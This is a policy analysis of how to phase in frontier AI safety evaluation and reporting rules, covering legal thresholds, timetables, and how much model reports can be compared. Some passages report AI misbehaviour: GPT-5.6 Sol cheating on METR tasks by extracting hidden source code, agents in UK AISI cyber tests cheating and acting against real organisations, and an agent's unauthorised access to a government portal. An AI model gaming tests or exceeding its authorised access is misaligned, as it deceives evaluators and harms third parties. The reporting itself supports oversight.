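# Phasing in safety evaluation and reporting standards for frontier AI developers

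## What has to be phased in, and the timetables already set

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A frontier developer is a company that trains one. Since 2024 the European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on how frontier developers assess the dangers of their models and what they publish about the results. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would do the same. The duties in these laws begin on different dates, and the EU and Illinois laws each introduce theirs in stages. Phasing in means deciding when each duty begins, whom it applies to, and what happens to models already on the market.

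In the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado explains that policymakers use the term for the few very capable models that might do exceptional harm, for instance by causing many deaths or losses of a billion dollars. The laws mostly pick out that group by the amount of computation that went into training. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315, the line is 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total. California and New York use the same number, while the EU uses 10²⁵, a tenth as much, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. (In the EU's AI Act, 10²⁵ is the point above which the law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk". General-purpose models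 below it have lighter duties.)

Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts cited by Mondaq expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A rule that starts in 2028 may therefore cover many more models than existed when it was drafted. The states soften this with a second threshold, applying the heavier duties only to "large" frontier developers, which in Illinois means those with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year, counting affiliates.

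### Tests, frameworks and reports

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether the safeguards around it hold. The state laws cover extreme harm. Illinois defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

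In a hypothetical test, a developer gives its new model 50 exercises in breaking into a practice computer. Software called a harness runs the model through the test and manages its tools and memory. The model succeeds on the first attempt in 31 exercises, or 62%. When the developer allows ten attempts at each exercise, the model succeeds at least once in 40 of them, or 80%. Both figures are correct, but the second includes extra attempts, which are a form of elicitation. Elicitation means the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to bring out what a model can do.

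Whether a score of 62% or 80% is worrying depends on the developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. Suppose the framework requires the developer to add safeguards before release once a model solves 70% of the exercises. The first-attempt score of 62% is below that threshold, and the ten-attempt score of 80% is above it. The developer then issues a model report (also called a system card or transparency report), which accompanies the model and gives its evaluations and their results. In it, the developer might write only that the model solved 62% of the exercises, below the 70% threshold. Readers who aren't told how many attempts the model had can't judge how reassuring that result is.

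The law does little to help that reader. In Illinois, a frontier developer must publish its website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use, none of which concerns danger. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. The summaries must be machine-readable, which would make it easier to gather results from many companies, but developers do not have to state the number of attempts, the harness or the elicitation method. Current reports differ a good deal on these points.

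### Disclosure, prescribed tests and outside checks

The requirements differ in how much they leave to the developer. Disclosure rules require the developer to publish what it does and what it finds, whatever that is. Rules that prescribe tests also set the method, such as the tasks, the number of attempts and the scoring. Outside checks have a third party audit the developer's conduct or test the model directly.

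Most of the law so far requires disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026. It lists four obligations common to all nine: to have a safety framework, to publish it at least in redacted form, to assess risks and to mitigate them.

The case for starting with disclosure is that too little is known about the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma." Lawmakers who act early may entrench ineffective policies, and those who wait may leave society exposed. California's law, SB 53, is meant to ease the dilemma by having companies disclose evidence that later rules can draw on, while public bodies gain the power to verify their claims. John Bailey similarly argues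 in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. Brookings likewise describes California's approach as building an information infrastructure for future policy.

The argument is good, but disclosure produces evidence for later rules only if the disclosures can be compared. Results from different tests under different conditions are weak evidence about which models are dangerous or which safeguards work.

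Disclosure rules can also carry penalties. Illinois prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The National Law Review reports that a large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Once a company publishes its framework, the state attorney general can therefore enforce it.

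Prescribed tests are much rarer. In Illinois, each large developer defines its own thresholds and decides how to assess models against them. The EU goes furthest, as Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. But most of the severe risks have no agreed protocol yet, and in practice developers still choose much of the method themselves.

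According to CSIS, New York's lawmakers began with a requirement for third-party checks in the RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) but dropped it after fierce opposition. California's lawmakers added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither state requires independent audits, which makes Illinois the first state to do so.

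Illinois requires an annual audit of compliance, though CSIS discusses the provision under the heading of third-party evaluations. The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially done what the law requires and whether its internal controls are sound, but does not have to test any models. For outside testing, the developer need only describe its approach in its framework and report the extent to which outsiders were involved. The federal government does test models before release, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but under voluntary agreements. By June 2026 the center had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

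### The decisions to make and the words for them

Rule-makers setting a timetable for these requirements have to decide what order to phase them in, including which developers and models come first. They also have to decide whether early adoption, which means following a new requirement before it binds, should be the default, with developers free to opt out, or optional. They must also keep results comparable while some developers follow the new rules and others the old. One way is restatement, which means recalculating earlier results under the new rule. Another is dual reporting, in which a developer publishes results for the same model under both rules. If the test itself has changed, statisticians can try linking, which uses anchors (models or test items measured under both versions) to estimate what a score on one version corresponds to on the other.

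These decisions interact. If early adoption is voluntary, the companies that move first will publish figures that cannot be compared with their rivals' figures, even before the rule takes effect.

A requirement's effective date is the day it becomes binding. Its enforcement date, which may be later, is the day authorities can start penalising breaches. Transition relief temporarily exempts developers from a requirement, or simplifies it for them, when they first apply it. An existing-model rule determines whether and when models released before the effective date must comply.

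Much of this vocabulary comes from accounting. The International Accounting Standards Board issued its lease standard, IFRS 16, in January 2016 with an effective date of 1 January 2019. Companies could adopt it earlier if they also applied the Board's new revenue standard. As transition relief, they could leave the previous year's figures unchanged.

### Timetables as of December 2026

| Regime and duty | Who is covered | Effective date | Enforcement date | Treatment of existing models |
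|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: documentation; for systemic-risk models also evaluation, mitigation and incident reports | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| California SB 53: safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; framework and risk summaries only if revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2026 | Same day | Model report only for new or substantially modified models |
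| New York RAISE Act: much the same duties as California | Largely as in California | 1 January 2027 | Same day | Probably as in California, given the 2026 amendment |
| Illinois SB 315, first stage: disclosure statement, model reports, incident reports | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; disclosure statement and risk summaries only if revenue exceeds $500 million | 1 January 2027 | Same day | Model report only for new or substantially modified models; disclosure statement covers any frontier model in operation |
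| Illinois SB 315, second stage: safety framework, annual audit | Developers above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | 1 January 2028; for audits, 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later | Same day | Framework applies to all the developer's frontier models |
| South Korea AI Basic Act: risk assessment and mitigation, incident monitoring | Operators of AI systems above a computation threshold set by decree | 22 January 2026 | Fines held back for at least a year | Unclear; the duty attaches to systems above the threshold, not to new releases |
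| Australia's plan: security, risk management, independent evaluation, incident reports, published frameworks | "Frontier AI" companies operating in Australia; no threshold yet | None set | None set | Not addressed |

Only the EU sets a later deadline for older models to comply. A provider that released a model in July 2025 has two years to bring it into line, while one that released a model a month later had to comply at once. In California, the duty to report arises when a developer releases a model. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the law's effective date, so a model released in December 2025 needs no report unless its developer substantially modifies it.

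Illinois uses the same trigger, and each developer sets out in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company could therefore keep improving an old model in small steps and claim that no single step required a report.

The New York entry is partly inferred. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that it be amended, and the amendment became law in March 2026. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the amendment brought the state "neatly into alignment with California". The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws as largely identical in scope, with some remaining differences.

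Illinois's two stages are slightly mismatched. From January 2027, a large developer's model report must summarise the risk assessments it made under its safety framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until January 2028. Read literally, the law requires a company that releases a model in mid-2027 to report on work done under a framework it need not have. This hardly matters in practice, because California already requires a framework from developers with revenue above the same $500 million threshold. If Illinois were acting alone, its reports would have little substance for the first year.

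The Illinois act has no formal scheme for early adoption, though it encourages developers to disclose more than it requires. Mondaq reports that OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to align with all three state laws, the day the Illinois House passed the bill in May 2026. That was about 19 months before the Illinois framework duty begins.

Australia's plan is at a much earlier stage, with none of its phasing decided. It followed an incident in June 2026 in which an OpenAI agent accessed a government health statistics portal without authorisation. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 10 November announcement came without draft legislation,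 a commencement date or thresholds. A bill is expected to reach Parliament in early 2027, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

The American rows are less certain. KPMG (2026) warns that some state AI laws may face challenge or preemption (displacement by federal law) under an executive order of December 2025. The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, said that it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

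The bill had not become law by 1 December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan was reworking it to preempt only state laws less stringent than the federal one. Illinois's framework and audit duties might never start under broad preemption, but under the reworked version they could survive wherever they are stricter than the federal rule. Illinois's own law also lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard that the state's emergency management agency designates, provided that the standard includes independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

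## Finding out how far current reports differ

Whoever sets the timetable needs to know first how comparable developers' reports are today. New rules can break comparisons that readers can make now, but if two reports were never comparable, there is no comparison for a careful transition to protect. To find out, they can list what a reader must know to compare two results, then check recent model reports against the list.

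| Field | What the reader needs to know |
|---|---|
| Test version | The edition, how many of its questions the developer used, and the answer format |
| Model version | Whether the developer tested the model it released or an earlier one |
| Safeguards | Which protections were active, and whether testers tried to get round them |
| Elicitation | Prompts, tools, extra training, and limits on time and computation |
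| Harness | The software that ran the test, and what it let the model remember |
| Attempts | Tries per task, and whether the score is an average or the best |
| Scoring | Who or what marked the answers, and what counted as success |
| Uncertainty | The number of runs and the margin of error |
| Human baseline | Which people took the same test, and how they scored |

Uncertainty is easy to overlook. The hypothetical model from earlier solved 31 of 50 hacking exercises, or 62%. With only 50 exercises, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 75%. That range includes the developer's threshold of 70%, so the developer can't show that the model is below the threshold, even if it reports everything else in full.

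### The STREAM checklist

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned a list of this kind into a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria. Three cover the threat, including which scenario the test bears on and what score would rule the danger out. Nine cover how the evaluators built and marked the test, three cover elicitation, three cover the model's performance, five cover comparison with humans, and five cover how the developer interpreted the results.

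For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. The minimum for elicitation is to state how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and which tools and supporting software it had. To earn the full point, the report must also give details such as limits on time or text length, the temperature (a setting that controls how random the answers are) and, if possible, example prompts. A developer that tested only an earlier version of its model must estimate how much that version's abilities differ from those of the released one.

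Some of these details would help an attacker. A developer can leave them out without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body vouches for them in the report.

STREAM counts only what appears in the model report. If a test's designers published human scores in their own paper and the developer does not repeat them, the developer gets no credit for them. The standard grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a poor test can earn full marks if the developer describes it thoroughly. It also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Red-teaming, in which experts probe a model freely, and trials of how much a model helps human volunteers would need further criteria.

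McCaslin and colleagues called the standard version 1 and thought it would be fairly simple to extend to other dangers such as cyberattacks. They are probably right about most of the criteria, but cyber tests usually run the model as an agent that takes many steps, so the harness matters a great deal. STREAM requires a highly detailed description of the harness for a full point, but a report can earn half a point with a general description, which may not have enough detail for a comparison.

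### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed reports of the time. For most of the tests, two researchers independently judged each criterion and wrote down their reasons, but for lack of time only one researcher made the first pass through the Gemini report. All three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had helped to write STREAM, so an outsider might have graded differently.

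They worked with a total of 23 criteria, apparently because they counted alternatives such as human and automated marking as one. For its best-reported test, each developer met these numbers of criteria at least in part:

- OpenAI (o3): 11 of the 20 that applied
- Anthropic (Claude Opus 4): 11 of 23
- Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro): 5 of 19

Reporting was uneven even within one document. OpenAI scored 11 of 20 for its reporting on a test of laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for its reporting on a set of long-form questions about biological risk.

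The developers did better collectively. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one developer, including eight that at least one developer met in full. No developer met the other seven, even in part. No report contained a sample question, a full description of elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would have overturned its conclusion about the model's danger.

All three developers used some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores, which Google DeepMind left out, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its result. A reader of all three reports therefore couldn't tell which differences between the models were larger than chance would produce.

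In OpenAI's report, the format of the same test made o3 look no better at virology than its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which designed the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, though it published that recommendation after OpenAI's report. When SecureBio ran both models on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached a ceiling.

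Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts to the same chart, and Gemini was ahead of the experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison is also flawed, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

Much of the missing information would have been easy to supply. The number of questions and the human scores are often in the paper that introduced the test, so the developer only has to copy them. Elicitation is harder to report, because a full account might help attackers or reveal commercial secrets.

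Three reports are a small sample, and they came from companies that already disclosed more than most. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. A regulator choosing a date in 2027 or 2028 should repeat the exercise on current reports, since the models in those three are now well over a year old.

### A wider check in 2026

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) offer more recent evidence in *Evaluation Cards*, though most of it concerns general benchmarks, not safety tests. They built a database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, drawn from leaderboards, test software and contributions from other researchers. They then used automated checks to see which details accompanied each result.

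At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The maximum length of the model's answers was missing in 95.6% of cases and the temperature in 93.9%. Every result from tests of agents lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none.

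The figure of exactly zero may be partly due to how the database collects developers' results, since Reed and colleagues found at least some elicitation details in many model reports. Even so, a regulator that gathered results from public sources today would usually lack the settings used to produce them.

For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where two or more organisations had published the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Among all pairs with results from more than one party, only 7.2% differed by that much, so the frequency of disagreement depends heavily on which results are counted. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

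### Twelve safety frameworks

A developer judges its test results against its own safety framework, so readers also need to know how precisely each framework defines its thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria, weighted by importance. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

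Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20%, Microsoft and Amazon with 18% each, xAI and NVIDIA with 16% each, Magic with 11%, Naver with 10% and Cohere with 8%. The last column below gives the score a developer would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision any of the twelve had.

| Area | Median | Highest score | Best provisions combined |
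|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The researchers deliberately measured a young industry against practices that other industries took decades to develop, which makes the low totals less alarming. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and this result matters more for comparing reports. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Two developers could therefore get the same score on the same test and reach opposite conclusions about safety, and readers would have no way to judge between them.

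Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so a company's score doesn't reflect whether it exceeds or breaks its promises. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model report, even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The criteria also give credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a threshold far too high to catch anything dangerous can score as well as a sensible one.

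The ranking depends on what the graders include. Meta finished a point above Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which assesses more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The researchers also disclose a conflict of interest. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Some of the scores are also out of date. They cover the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and OpenAI has since published its Frontier Governance Framework. A rule-maker could reuse the criteria but shouldn't rely on the ranking.

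### How much procedure moves a result

Details missing from a report matter because they can change scores by much more than a point or two. The clearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. It isn't a safety test, but the organisation behind it tested one model with two harnesses and published both sets of results.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse earlier work. The model ran at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it reasons before acting.

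| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different rows. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points when both run at maximum effort and 80.5 at low effort, because effort greatly changes scores in the Standard harness but hardly changes them in the other. Adding a fixed number of points therefore can't convert a score from one harness to the other, and a report that named the harness but omitted the effort setting would still mislead readers.

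OpenAI had noticed the effect two months earlier with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the poor results to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra are consistent with this result.

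Press coverage then compared scores from the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. The apparent gain was 92.1 points, against 54.9 points when both models used the Standard harness, so about 37 points of it came from changing the harness.

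The right figure depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built. The Provider Adapter figure matters more for a test of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker would use whatever works best. But a ranking of developers would be unfair if each one chose its own harness.

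Scoring can have just as large an effect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon: the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. On one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's three ways of treating these attempts led to very different results:

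- Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard rule, gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving the cheating attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data.
- Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours, about 24 times the first figure.

METR regards none of these estimates as robust. Which one is used changes how the model compares with its rivals. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could apply the same rule on cheating and still get different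 results.

METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A report that gave only the time horizon would have left out these reasons.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Public bodies have had the same trouble when testing models together. In 2024 several governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which now has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and the European Union. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the network's first joint exercise ran the same model on two software platforms, Moonshot and Inspect. The first lesson the network drew was that small differences in method can have a large impact on results. These agencies were cooperating, documented their methods for one another and had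 no product to sell, so competing companies are unlikely to do better without agreed rules.

The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, covered tests in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes presented it in Paris in February 2025, in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), which carries the network's later name, the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes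 to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) notes.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests. The two models reached about 57% and 35% in their best languages. An earlier exercise, which tested conversation, had found rates of up to about 99%. The institutes took this as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe, but they warned that the data were limited and that the models and topics had changed between exercises. These changes make even the institutes' own successive tests hard to compare, so the drop from 99% to 57% can't be attributed to any single cause.

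The network has since begun to write common guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first best-practice document, completed around a meeting in Seoul. One of the document's four parts deals with comparability and covers the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them. The document complements NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026. Both are advice for evaluators and are not binding on developers.

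### What disclosure can fix and what needs a common test

A reporting rule is enough where the developer already has the information, such as how many attempts it allowed, which version of the model it tested and which safeguards were active. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their criteria and found that many took only a few sentences. Developers can send sensitive elicitation details to an independent body.

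METR got both 11.3 hours and more than 270 hours from the same runs by counting the cheating differently. A slightly stronger rule could deal with some scoring differences like this by requiring developers to publish results under both methods. This would need no new testing, but regulators would still have to agree on what counts as cheating and how to detect it.

Disclosure can't make results comparable when developers ran different tests. If OpenAI states that o3 took the single-answer version of the virology test, readers know not to compare its 59% with another model's score on the harder version. But they still don't know how o3 would have done on the harder version, and SecureBio had to run the test again to find out. Disclosing the harness has the same limit, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show. Comparison is hardest when the test is private. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included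 a test of 33 unpublished questions about biological weapons. A sample question would help readers understand what the test measures, but they still wouldn't know how Gemini would have scored.

To compare models from different companies, developers or an outside body must run a common test, with the same questions, limits and scoring for every model. The harness, the software that runs the model during the test, is the difficult part to agree on, because a neutral one may understate what a model can do if its developer trained it to work with particular features. ARC Prize now publishes labelled results from both neutral harnesses and developers' own. A regulator could do the same, using a shared harness to compare companies and each developer's own to estimate what its model can do.

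## Choosing which requirements come first

A rule requiring developers to publish what they already know about their tests could take effect within months, but someone has to build and check a shared test before the law can require it. The requirements that would prevent the most harm are often the least ready, so rule-makers can't rank them by importance alone.

They can instead score each requirement on five criteria:

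- Severity: how bad the harm is, and how directly the requirement prevents it
- Maturity: whether experts can measure what the requirement relies on, and agree on how
- Cost: the money, staff and delay it imposes on developers and the regulator
- Dependence: which other rules, tests and institutions must exist before it can work
- Reversal: how easily the rule-maker can undo it if it proves a mistake

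Regulators don't always have to delay an immature requirement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems by cause. Some persist because scientists disagree, others because frontier AI fits badly with established risk management, and others because companies haven't done what experts already agree on. A legal deadline helps when companies are slow to adopt an accepted practice. It can't settle a scientific disagreement, and imposing one before experts agree may produce a test that few of them trust.

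It also matters whether the harm can be reversed, not just the rule. Although a legislature can repeal a bad law, nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once its developer has published them.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues use a similar list to find measures worth taking even if the danger proves small. They add that a measure shouldn't systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies. Incident reporting could disadvantage them, because a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents to report than a careless one.

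### Scoring six requirements

The scores below run from 1 to 5, and a high score favours an early start. A 5 for cost therefore means the requirement is cheap, and a 5 for dependence means it needs little else in place first. The scores are illustrative, and another rule-maker could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Requirement | Severity | Maturity | Cost | Dependence | Reversal | Total |
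|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Published frameworks | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Standard report fields | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 |
| Prescribed evaluations | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Independent audits | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Release conditions tied to results | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

Incident reporting comes first mainly because it places little burden on developers, who have to report only when something has gone wrong. In California, developers must report within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

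Governments don't yet agree on what counts as an incident, which keeps the maturity score down. California's law covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls, and a loss of control that results in death or bodily injury. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, has a broader definition, which covers any significant action that an AI agent takes without being instructed to and that compromises the limits set by its operator. If an agent broke out of a test and into another company's computers, the federal definition would probably apply, but California's might not if nobody was hurt and the agent hadn't deceived its developer.

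A duty that binds only developers would also miss some incidents. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Published frameworks can be required with almost nothing else in place, and the largest developers already have them. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks' weakness is that they only loosely define the risk the company will accept.

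Standard report fields score lowest on severity, since knowing a test's temperature setting doesn't stop an attack. They matter for what they make possible later. STREAM gives regulators a starting point for chemical and biological risks, though tests of agents need further fields. Hurel's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* reports that participants in an expert discussion at RUSI, a London defence think tank, similarly put a shared framework ahead of a definitive regulatory model.

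Prescribed evaluations could reveal a danger before release, but how to run them is not yet settled. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changed the agent's measured ability and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. A law that set the cap too low would make models look safer than they are.

If the law requires outside testing, the testers also need access to the models. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* refers to reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending a US review. UK AISI is now testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it relies on voluntary agreements with the developers.

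Audits need a standard and qualified people to apply it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, assumes that no healthy market in independent verification exists today. California will not require auditors who check AI systems for compliance with state law to register until January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Illinois's audits begin a year earlier.

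A release condition forbids a developer to release a model until its test results meet a set standard. No other requirement addresses severe harm so directly, but it needs a trusted test, an agreed threshold and a regulator that can decide quickly. An inaccurate test can lead the regulator to block a useful model or approve one that it should have stopped.

### Checking the order

The rule-maker should place each requirement after whatever it relies on, regardless of the totals. In a total, high scores on other criteria can offset a high cost, but they can't make up for a missing prerequisite. Nobody can audit a company's compliance with a framework that doesn't exist, so those audits have to follow the framework. Release conditions likewise have to follow the tests they use.

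The ranking also depends on how the criteria are weighted. Someone who believes a catastrophe is close will want severity to count for more than the other criteria. If severity counts double, release conditions score 15 and rank above audits, which score 14. Release conditions rank above prescribed evaluations once severity counts more than three times as much as each other criterion, and above incident reporting only when severity counts more than six times as much.

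The three disclosure requirements rank above the other three until severity is given about 3.7 times the weight of each other criterion. The order among evaluations, audits and release conditions is much less firm, and a rule-maker could defend several orderings.

Political support limits what a legislature can pass, though it isn't among the criteria. Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Congress needs 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto. He sees some signs, though not clear ones, of majorities that large for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and "kill switches" that would let someone shut down a dangerous model. If he is right, Congress could pass some of the strongest powers before the modest ones that would help it use them well.

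### The case for disclosure first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind California's approach. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader safety bill. The report doesn't endorse any particular law, but SB 53 follows much of its advice.

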